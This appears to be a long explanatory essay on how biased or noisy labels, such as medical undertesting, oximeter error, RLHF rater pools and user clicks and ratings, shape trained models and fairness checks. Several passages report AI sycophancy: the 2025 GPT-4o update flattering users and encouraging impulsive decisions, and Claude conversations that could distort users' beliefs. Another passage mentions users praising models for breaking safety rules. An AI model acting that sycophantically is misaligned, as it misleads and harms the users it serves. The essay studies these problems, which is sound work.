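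*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, by Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), measured how much testing differs in practice. They matched Black and white emergency patients at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and Ann Arbor, by age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score nurses give on arrival. Matching left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

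Before matching, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients in Boston had a complete blood count, a basic blood test. After matching, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%, so most of the difference came from who came in and why. The matched rates for blood cultures, which detect serious infections, were 10.3% for white patients and 9.5% for Black patients. Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test, which checks for heart damage (19.3%, compared with 17.2% of white patients). The results in Ann Arbor were similar.

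These differences are small. If the missing blood cultures would have been positive as often as those taken, the records would understate Black patients' infections by roughly 8% compared with white patients'. The real figure may well be lower, since doctors are more likely to skip a test when they don't expect it to find anything. The study also can't show whether Black patients had too few tests or white patients had too many, and it didn't test how the differences would affect a model trained on the records. Undertesting is a proven cause of wrong labels, but these differences are not evidence of a large effect in emergency departments.

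The direction of the effect also depends on what developers do with untested patients. Suppose doctors in the example above also test 300 of A's healthy patients and 100 of B's. A developer who discards untested patients will find infections in 90 of 390 patients in A (23%) and 60 of 160 in B (38%). The same undertesting now makes B look sicker than A, though the true rate is 10% in both.

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call a similar effect "bias reversal". They analyze labels that exist only when a biased person acts, as when a police officer searches someone. If officers search members of one group on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those searches will find anything, and a model trained on the results may rate the group as less suspicious. In their basic mathematical model, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the algorithm favors it.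 They also show that an algorithm can inherit the bias instead when the labels or the way the data are selected are different.

### A model that did not copy its labels

A model can also fail to reproduce an error in its labels because its inputs don't reveal whom the error affects. A possible example is a system that uses reflected radio waves to track a sleeping person's breathing and estimates blood oxygen from it. In *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained the system on recordings from three sleep studies with 5,765 participants. The labels were pulse oximeter readings, which tend to be too high on dark skin.

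Black participants had higher average oxygen levels than white participants in the labels, but the gap was smaller in the model's predictions. He and colleagues conclude that the model "corrects or reduces" the oximeter's bias, because breathing and radio signals don't depend on skin color.

Their explanation is consistent with the formula for the best prediction. (The model minimizes absolute rather than squared error, but the reasoning is much the same.) If skin color can't be inferred from breathing, the model has to spread the oximeter's error over everyone, so "corrects" is too strong a word. If oximeters read 1.5 points too high for a fifth of the participants, the model's estimates would be about 0.3 points too high for every participant.

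But the same result could also come from a model that predicts weakly. The predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the labels, and a model that explains only part of the variation tends to make predictions closer to the average. That would shrink a real difference in oxygen between the groups as well as a false one. The researchers had no arterial blood samples, so they couldn't tell which kind of difference the model had removed.

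Breathing might also reveal race indirectly. The three sleep studies recruited different populations, so if their recordings differ recognizably, those differences could contain clues about race that the model uses. Training a second model to predict race from the breathing signal would test this. The absence of a skin-color signal is a plausible but so far unproven explanation for the result.

The system's design also allows race as an input, although He and colleagues used only gender and sleep stage. Adding race would probably have brought the predictions closer to the oximeter's readings but further from patients' true oxygen levels, because the model could then have learned the oximeter's error for each racial group.

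### Why a fairness check can miss the problem

Developers often test a model for *calibration*, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. The health-cost software roughly passed this test. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

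A model that predicts its labels accurately for each group will pass a test that compares its predictions with those same labels. Passing shows that the model has learned the record well, but the record may be wrong. In this case, no score could have passed for both cost and health, because equally sick Black and white patients had different costs.

Other fairness rules constrain the decisions themselves. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) ask which of these rules still hold in reality when a developer enforces them on faulty data. They imagine a lender who accepts applicants above a cutoff score, which can differ by group. The records wrongly list either some creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group B as bad risks or, in a second case, some bad risks in the advantaged group A as creditworthy.

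| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Errors about creditworthy people in B | Errors about bad risks in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants accepted | Holds | Holds |
| Equal true positive rates | Share of creditworthy applicants accepted | Holds | Generally fails |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of bad risks accepted | Fails | Holds |

Demographic parity holds because it doesn't use the labels. An example shows why the other two differ. Suppose B has 100 creditworthy applicants, 70 of them above the cutoff, and 100 bad risks, 20 of them above it. The records mislabel a random fifth of the creditworthy applicants as bad risks. Of the 80 who keep the right label, 56 are above the cutoff, which is still 70%. But the recorded bad risks now number 120, with 34 above the cutoff, so the false positive rate appears to be 28% when it is really 20%. A lender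 trying to match a 20% rate in group A would raise B's cutoff even though B's true rate already matches.

Experiments on real credit and income data mostly agreed with the theory. With FICO credit scores, label errors for creditworthy Black applicants raised the violation of equal false positive rates from below 0.01 to about 0.04. The fairness rules also helped in practice, because without any of them, even fairly modest label errors led the simulated lender to reject every Black applicant.

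A fairness rule can leave people worse off even when it is met. When the errors were about B, both groups faced higher cutoffs than they would have with correct labels. Equal shares of creditworthy applicants in each group still got loans, but those shares were smaller. The results also assume that errors are equally likely at every score. Undertesting may break this assumption, since doctors are probably more likely to miss mild cases than severe ones.

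The rules are less robust to errors in the inputs. If the data understate the scores of B's members, all three generally fail, although equal true positive rates still hold if the error affects only the bad risks, and equal false positive rates still hold if it affects only the creditworthy. But Liao and Naghizadeh assume that the lender learns its cutoffs from faulty scores and then applies them to correct ones. A hospital that trains a model on readings from a biased oximeter will probably keep using that oximeter. The faulty readings would then affect training and use in the same way, so with correct labels the hospital could still equalize any of these rates. But this wouldn't recover the information the sensor loses on darker skin.

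## Whose judgments do rater pools record, and how accurately?

In RLHF, the labels are raters' choices between answers. As with medical records, some people are missing from these data, and others are included but recorded inaccurately.

### Who supplies the comparisons

Outsiders know little about the people whose choices train today's leading chatbots. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) says that most model providers depend heavily on RLHF, with little transparency about the process. Public datasets provide more information about raters, but a company may train its products on quite different data.

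*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three datasets of human preferences: HH, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2022; PRISM (2024); and the paper's own dataset, Community Alignment, which Meta released. These figures come from the paper's February 2026 version.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
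| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links choices to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

HH averages nearly 1,500 comparisons per rater, so one person's habits could affect almost 1% of the data. PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, with census-matched samples from Britain and the United States. Community Alignment hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labeling company, for $28 to $90 an hour.

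### Who is missing

Even Community Alignment required its raters to know some English. Raters in Brazil judged answers in Portuguese, but the instructions were in English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so staff could check the quality of their work. People who spoke only Portuguese or Hindi couldn't take part, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent places where people don't speak English at all.

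The team had aimed for raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI. In India, 69% of the raters were men, 74% were aged 18 to 34, and only 4% (about 50 people) were 55 or older. Among the American raters, 77% had at least a post-secondary qualification. The team ran a second round of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 people who roughly matched its targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but it gave up on balancing education.

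A developer could give the 50 older Indian raters more weight to make up for their small number. This wouldn't bring in older people who don't read English, and it would magnify any errors in those 50 people's records.

### Who takes part but leaves a poor record

Raters over 55 had so much trouble with Community Alignment's software that they needed help by video call, and their work was often late or incomplete. The interface clearly took them more effort to use, but this doesn't show that it also led them to choose the wrong answer more often. The team could test that by giving raters of different ages some of the same comparisons twice.

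Raters may also guess what other people want. Community Alignment's instructions told its raters to ignore "what you think the company or others might value." A rater who guesses what is popular anyway will record the majority's preference instead of their own, which is a form of measurement bias.

Sometimes the answer a person wants isn't among the choices. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, to choose between answers that expressed different values, then compared their choices with the default answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people, because nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four answers to an everyday question, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

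One of their examples is a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, but if every option is secular, they can only pick the one they dislike least. The survey found that values differ widely within countries and are distributed similarly across them, so this problem affects people in every country.

### How often do raters agree with themselves?

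One simple way to check a rater is to ask the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better."

If mistakes are independent and equally likely on every comparison, labels with accuracy p agree at a rate of p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement implies 80% accuracy. But the sample is tiny, and some people may really have changed their minds.

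In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases in PRISM where the same participant had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think people often have no real opinion about such an answer but have to give a score anyway.

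They also tested whether some groups are less consistent than others, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. For each rater and topic, they divided the variation in the person's scores within that topic by the variation in random sets of prompts the person had rated. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores were no more consistent within the topic than across random prompts. The ratio was 0.044 higher for women and 0.031 higher for Black raters, and neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Age, education, income and politics also explained very little, and the ratio depended much more on the topic than on the person.

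This is some evidence against large differences in label accuracy between groups, but the measure is crude. People count as inconsistent if they give different scores to different prompts on the same topic, which may only show that they read carefully. The measure is also based on harm ratings rather than choices between answers, and it can't detect difficulties that made people drop out.

Consistency checks also miss people who understand the question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each can still answer consistently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found this kind of difference when they analyzed what PRISM's participants wrote about the AI they wanted. Truthfulness was the most common request, and 49% of participants asked for it, but some of them wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

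### Estimating each rater's reliability

Most preference datasets contain few repeated questions, so researchers often estimate reliability from how well raters agree. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from 1979. They assume that every comparison has one true answer: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely they are to record each answer, depending on which one is true. For example, a rater who avoids taking sides will often record a tie when one response is better.

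Nobody knows the true answers or the confusion matrices in advance. The method makes initial estimates and then alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates the true answer to each comparison. For each possible answer, it starts with how common that answer is overall, and multiplies this by each rater's chance of recording the label they did if that answer were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
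2. It updates the confusion matrices. Among comparisons where the first response is probably better, it works out how often each rater recorded each label, and it does the same for the other two answers.

Once the estimates settle, a rater's reliability score is their chance of recording the true answer, averaged over the three possible true answers. Huang and colleagues then train the policy on the most probable answers, leaving out comparisons that are probably ties. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree get more weight, though evenly split ones still get at least half as much as unanimous ones.

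Other models let a rater's precision vary with context. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let k, the number that reflects how closely a rater's choices follow the scores, depend on the rater's characteristics x, such as age or gender:

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x) × (r(y) − r(y′))))

Training alternates between adjusting the scores r and adjusting k. Everyone shares the same scores, so if a group wants something different, the model may treat its members as imprecise.

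Suppose two answers, y and y′, have a margin of 2, and every rater's true k is 1. All the younger raters prefer y. So do 70% of the older raters, but the other 30% prefer y′ just as strongly. Older raters will then choose y about 65% of the time, and if the scores stay the same, the model will estimate their k as 0.31. This rates them less than a third as precise as younger raters, although they chose just as carefully. If most older raters preferred y′, their estimated k would be negative, which Liu and colleagues interpret as non-expert or adversarial behavior.

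### Nine raters agree and a tenth differs

The same thing can happen to one person. Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. In 60 pairs, one answer contains a factual error and everyone prefers the other. In the other 40, both answers are correct, but one is a table and the other is in plain sentences. Nine raters prefer the tables. The tenth is blind, uses a screen reader that reads text aloud, and finds plain sentences much easier to follow. The nine each choose the wrong answer by mistake 5% of the time, while the tenth never does.

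The confusion-matrix method will treat the tables as truly better, because nine fairly consistent raters say they are. Those nine will get reliability scores of about 0.95. The tenth, who is the most careful, will get about 0.60, because their choices match the supposed truth in only 60 of the 100 pairs. Asking everyone to repeat the task would give the opposite ranking, because the tenth would repeat every choice and the others about 90% of theirs.

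A simple majority vote would also ignore the tenth rater's preference for plain sentences, but the reliability score does more harm because it also applies to the rater's judgments on other questions. Suppose the tenth rater is never wrong about which answer has a factual error, but disagrees about this with one of the nine on a new pair that only the two of them rate. The method will compare 0.95 × 0.40 with 0.05 × 0.60 and give the other rater a 93% chance of being right.

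Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found a similar problem in simulations. They created 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and varied how often the two groups held different opinions. They then tested majority voting and four other, more elaborate methods, all of which assume one true label. As disagreement between the groups increased, all five still recovered the majority's labels but got more of the minority's wrong.

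Some methods go further and reverse a dissenter's choices. The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learns a trust value for each rater, which can be negative. If the tenth rater had judged only the 40 pairs about layout, this value would probably be negative, and the method would count every choice of plain sentences as evidence for tables.

The method is meant to counter saboteurs. In simulations with ten raters, it learned the right preferences about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. When adversaries were in the majority, it treated them as reliable and reversed the reliable raters' choices. It cannot distinguish a saboteur from someone who consistently wants something else, so in practice it counts raters as reliable when they agree with the majority.

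### Why developers filter anyway

Some disagreement between raters comes from error, and some comes from their beliefs and experiences. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing only the first kind. While collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 raters who failed quality or performance checks. They looked for people who pasted in the same explanations or seemed to be using AI to write them. They also planted test questions with only one relevant answer, so a wrong choice was unlikely to reflect a difference in values. In one, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and the wrong answers were a recipe, a joke and something about a Mediterranean cruise.

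Filtering out careless raters can also protect small groups, which have fewer careful raters to outvote the careless ones. Ivey and colleagues found that raising the rate of random labels from 0 to 25% made the minority's estimated labels about 4 percentage points less accurate, even with a method designed to preserve minority opinions. A developer who keeps careless raters out of concern for minority groups may therefore harm those groups.

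Reliability weighting can improve the trained model too. Huang and colleagues tested their method on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters. With one common training method, it raised a small Llama model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%, but slightly lowered a Qwen model's, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain was on another dataset, where ordinary training had gone badly wrong and weighting raised the win rate from 6.1% to 26.1%. In simulated robot-control tasks, Hosseini and colleagues found that training collapsed when it treated adversarial raters like everyone else. These results support using such methods, but we can't tell from an overall win rate whether people like the tenth rater were better or worse off.

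### Whom the filters remove

Which raters are removed depends on the filter. A test question with a recipe as a wrong answer is unlikely to exclude anyone for their values. Checking written explanations is riskier, because Community Alignment's raters had to write in English even when judging answers in Hindi. A rater might choose carefully but explain the choice badly, and two explanations rated low quality were enough for removal. The total of 350 doesn't show how often this happened, or whether it happened more in some groups than others.

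Raters can get low reliability scores because they did little work. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found that most of the lowest-scoring raters had labeled too few comparisons for the method to estimate their accuracy well. If older raters leave more work unfinished, as they did in Community Alignment, they may get low scores for this reason alone. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer could reduce the risk by requiring a minimum number of labels before using a rater's score.

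Filtering can also shift the opinions in a dataset without changing its demographics much. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. When they repeatedly drew panels of five raters from only the more consistent half, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 17 prompts. Age, race and gender barely predicted consistency, so a developer who checked only the demographics of the remaining raters would probably miss the change. The less consistent raters may have been careless, or they may have been more sensitive to differences between prompts, in which case removing them would make the data worse.

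Some filters remove comparisons instead of people. Huang and colleagues' method classified 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple averaging, and left them out of training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only the "much better" choices to test models, because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent. Filtering makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it could also remove the questions on which people want different things.

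Developers can screen out careless raters without assuming that everyone shares one true answer. The model in Ivey and colleagues' study gives each group its own true answer and estimates how often each rater ignores it and labels at random. In simulations, the model recovered most of the minority's labels, but it needs enough raters from each group. When the minority made up 30% of raters, the model reached 92% accuracy with five labels per item. When the minority made up only 10%, it was less accurate than that even with fifteen. On real data, the model improved predictions of how polite different groups found a text, but made no significant difference to predictions of offensiveness.

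It also requires data on which group each rater belongs to. Datasets usually record age, gender and ethnicity, which would not show that the tenth rater uses a screen reader.

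## What do clicks, ratings and silence reveal about different users?

Paid raters judge every pair of answers they receive, but ordinary users don't have to judge any, so developers learn what they think in two other ways. Some users leave *voluntary ratings*, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nearly all produce *implicit feedback*, which is behavior that developers can use to evaluate an answer, though the user did it for another reason. Examples are clicking a link, lingering on a page (dwell time), copying an answer, and rephrasing a question that the chatbot misunderstood.

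*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes user feedback as a potentially cheap and representative way to monitor AI systems. Feedback is representative only if different kinds of users give it about equally often and mean the same thing by it.

Most answers get no feedback, and silence is hard to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a reply from a casual conversation, however much they liked it. A copy appears in the log only if the user is satisfied and also acts, so counting every uncopied answer as a failure mislabels some answers that users liked.

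### When one group leaves ten times as much feedback

Suppose groups A and B each receive 10,000 answers, half of them short and half long. Group A likes 80% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones, and group B likes the reverse, so each group likes 60% of its answers overall. But group A rates 10% of its answers, while group B rates only 1%. Group A therefore supplies 1,000 of the 1,100 ratings, or about 91%.

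| | Short answers liked | Long answers liked |
|---|---|---|
| True figures for both groups together | 60% | 60% |
| Ratings as collected | 76% | 44% |
| Ratings weighted correctly | 60% | 60% |
| Ratings weighted as if B's response rate were 2% | 67% | 53% |

A developer who trains on the ratings as collected will conclude that short answers are much better. Every rating is accurate, but the ratings don't cover all users equally.

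*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by weighting each rating by 1 divided by the probability that the user would leave one. Each of A's ratings counts 10 times, and each of B's counts 100 times. For short answers, A's 400 likes become 4,000 and B's 20 likes become 2,000. The total is 6,000 likes out of 10,000 answers, which is the true figure.

The correction makes the result less precise, because a misclick by someone in B counts as much as ten by people in A. The 550 weighted ratings of short answers are about as informative as 180 equally weighted ones.

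### Why weighting often fails

The 10% and 1% are invented, because no published study seems to have measured who leaves feedback on chatbots, whether by age, language, disability or anything else. Frik and colleagues note that user research on these feedback tools is scarce. In their review of 32 products that ask for feedback on generative AI, the buttons were often hard to find and the wording unclear. This may well deter some people more than others, but the researchers studied the tools' design, not who responds.

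A company can see from its own logs how often each account leaves a rating. To correct for a group's low response rate, it also has to know who belongs to the group. In the last row of the table, the company guesses that B's rate is 2% when it is really 1%, and short answers still appear better, though by less than before.

Knowing each group's overall response rate isn't enough to correct the ratings if people's opinion of an answer affects whether they rate it. Suppose B's members rate 0.5% of the answers they like and 2% of those they dislike. If they like 6,000 answers and dislike 4,000, they give 30 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, so only 27% of their ratings are positive even though they liked 60% of the answers. Multiplying all of B's ratings by the same number doesn't change that percentage. The company would need separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, but it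 can't calculate them without knowing how many of the silent users were satisfied.

Weighting also fails when the probability of a rating is close to zero. If B's members rated one answer in 10,000, the developer would expect only one rating from the whole group and would have to count it 10,000 times. If they never rated anything, the developer would have no ratings from them to weight.

A system can cause this problem itself by never showing people what they would like. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, analyze a mathematical model of a website that shows each user two items at a time. Everyone quite likes popular items, while niche items appeal strongly to a small minority and hardly at all to anyone else. They prove that if the minority is small enough, the site gets the most engagement by never showing niche items. The minority then have no chance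 to click on what they like best, so the site never learns about their tastes.

As an alternative, they propose showing one item of each kind at first, then dropping the niche items if a user's choices suggest a lack of interest. In one version of the model, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises the benefit to users by 53%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that a system can find out what a minority wants with little loss of engagement.

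Some evidence from real data suggests that people who leave less feedback get worse service. In *Retrieval Augmentation via User Interest Clustering* (2024), Lyu, Zeng and colleagues trained a simple recommender on a public dataset of movie ratings, and its recommendations were most accurate for the most active users. Light users may also have had less predictable tastes, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from having less data on them.

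### Estimating what silence means

Wang and colleagues' method tries to learn from silence without assuming that it means dissatisfaction. For each answer, the method estimates two probabilities: that a user would be satisfied with it, and that a user would act on it, for example by copying it. Training alternates between two steps:

1. It uses the current estimates to calculate how likely it is that each user who didn't copy an answer was satisfied anyway.
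2. It treats these results as partial labels and updates both estimates.

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with an answer, and only satisfied users ever copy it. If 90% of satisfied users copy answers of this kind, a user who doesn't copy it has only a 29% chance of being satisfied. If 5% do, the chance is 79%, so a system can learn almost nothing from the user's silence.

To test the method, they took three datasets in which every answer already had a rating and hid many of the ratings to simulate silence. They measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model could explain. Treating silence as dissatisfaction explained 12%, 15% and 55% on the three datasets. Adding inverse-probability weights without changing how silence was treated hardly helped, with 6%, 15% and 59%. The new method explained 31%, 52% and 79%. A chatbot trained with its reward model also gave safer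 answers, according to an AI judge.

These are good results on simulated feedback, but real users may be harder to model. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities in the first step are correct, but researchers can't confirm that from the log alone. A 20% copy rate could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and a quarter of them copy the answer, or that 25% are satisfied and four-fifths of them copy it. The method can only distinguish between such explanations by using patterns across many answers.

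The method also estimates the probability of acting from the prompt and the answer, not from the user. If A and B ask the same questions, it gives them the same probability, so it can't correct the imbalance in the example above. It could be extended to include information about users, but only if the developer has that information.

### Complaints, corrections and praise

Users also give feedback in their follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of chatbot conversations: LMSYS, from a website where people compare models, and WildChat, from a service that offered users free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. They sorted the users' feedback into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information.

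In 109 hand-labeled conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for going along with an inappropriate request, and in the LMSYS dataset many of them were encouraging it to break its safety rules. A developer who trains a model to earn praise may therefore give extra influence to people who want it to go along with such requests.

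Written feedback is also hard to detect automatically. Liu and colleagues had a language model look for it in whole conversations. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. If the model misses more complaints from people who write indirectly or in an unfamiliar dialect, those people will seem more satisfied than they are.

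Training on users' complaints had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to replace those users had complained about, using either the complaint or the original request alone. They then trained two small models on the new answers. Using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short, two-part questions. But it lowered scores in all four comparisons on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8.

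Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies in how researchers evaluate the results. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user instead of only inactive ones. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without feedback from a simulated user. They repeated the test with feedback from real conversations.

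| Model and data | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, inserted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Smaller model, inserted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Larger model, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

A strong language model then compared the two versions without seeing the feedback. Among the real cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, this judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to score answers, so their disappointing results may be partly due to the judge missing what users had noticed.

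The evidence is stronger for the inserted errors than for real conversations. A second language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared some of its judgments with human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between them was 0.81 for the inserted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback.

They also had a model discard feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, which removed about half of the real feedback. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Discarding such feedback makes sense when training a model to give everyone the same answer. But if most users eat meat, the vegans will have to keep correcting the chatbot, and the filter will keep removing their corrections.

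### The same click can mean different things

Even if everyone left the same amount of feedback, it might not mean the same thing from everyone. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) note that developers build recommender systems to predict clicks in the hope of identifying preferences, although people can click mindlessly.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate how much each kind of behavior on Twitter revealed about whether a user valued a post. Their model treats value as a hidden yes-or-no quantity that influences clicks, replies and other actions. To connect this hidden value to something observable, they assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" on a post does not value it. They also had to specify which actions tend to lead to others.

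They fitted the model to three days of notifications sent to millions of users. Starting from an even chance that a user valued a post, a click raised the probability to 65%, a reply to 93%, and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 95%. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. An earlier version of the model put the probability after a click at only 32%, because it did not account for how often people click on a post before deciding they want to see fewer like it.

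The model is a clear improvement on counting all engagement as equally good, but it uses the same figures for every user. Suppose fast readers linger on 60% of the posts they value and 5% of those they don't, while slow readers linger on 95% and 60%. If both groups value half the posts they see, there is a 92% chance that a fast reader values a post they linger on, but only a 61% chance that a slow reader does. A model fitted mostly to fast readers would therefore overestimate how much slow readers like what they see. Milli and colleagues checked whether the ranking of behaviors looked sensible, and they recommend comparing the estimates with users' own survey answers. Making that comparison separately for different groups would reveal such differences.

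Clicks can also reveal less about what people want when they are in a hurry. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 people to choose four movies from recommendations by strangers. They randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a fast countdown clock, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow one. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender seemed to share their race and gender. In the unhurried group, the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant.

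The researchers then trained a separate ranking algorithm on each group's choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed recommendations from people like the user 2.7 positions higher than the rest, compared with about 1 position for the other algorithm. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again more biased (3.3 positions against 1.9), but the participants showed no significant preference under either condition.

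Agan and colleagues also examined Facebook, where people scroll through posts quickly but add friends more carefully. They asked 662 American users how much they wanted to see each post in their feeds. Facebook ranked posts from friends of the user's own race higher than posts from other friends, even when users wanted to see them equally. The researchers found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions. Results were similar in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims. This fits their theory that hasty behavior produces more biased algorithms, but Facebook's two algorithms also differ in many other ways.

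If some groups are in more of a hurry than others when they use a service, their clicks may be a less accurate record of what they want. The movie experiment supports only part of this argument, because the researchers randomly chose which people had to hurry and didn't study who hurries in everyday life.

### When ChatGPT learned from thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

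OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

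OpenAI's usual checks didn't prevent the release. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. The user trials also relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault in those ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

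The episode shows that voluntary ratings can affect a major chatbot, but not that they favored one group of users over another. OpenAI's account doesn't break down who left the ratings. If people who enjoy flattery click thumbs-up while people who dislike it close the window, the first group will have more influence, but nobody has published the data needed to check whether this happens.

People may also approve of answers that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In some, the chatbot agreed that a user was being persecuted, and in others it wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, which risked distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer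 than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. But in a separate set of conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of these users may have wanted to hand over their decisions. Others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given at the time doesn't show which group a user is in.

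Such conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot's behavior had changed, users had come to trust it more, or different people had started leaving ratings.

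## Does noisier feedback give a group less say in a shared reward model?

Developers usually train one reward model on everyone's pooled choices. When groups disagree, the group with noisier labels loses influence, and a simple calculation shows how much.

### How accuracy becomes influence

Suppose group A wants short answers to a question and group B wants long ones. A label favors the short answer if a rater from A recorded their preference correctly or a rater from B recorded theirs wrongly:

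share of labels for A's answer = A's share × A's accuracy + B's share × (1 − B's accuracy)

The two shares add up to 1, so this is the same as

1/2 + A's share × (A's accuracy − 1/2) − B's share × (B's accuracy − 1/2)

Each group therefore pulls toward its own answer with a strength of

share of labels × (label accuracy − 1/2)

The formula subtracts a half because coin tosses would be right half the time and favor neither answer. A hundred labels with 90% accuracy are equivalent to 80 perfect labels and 20 coin tosses. At 65% accuracy, they are equivalent to 30 perfect labels and 70 coin tosses.

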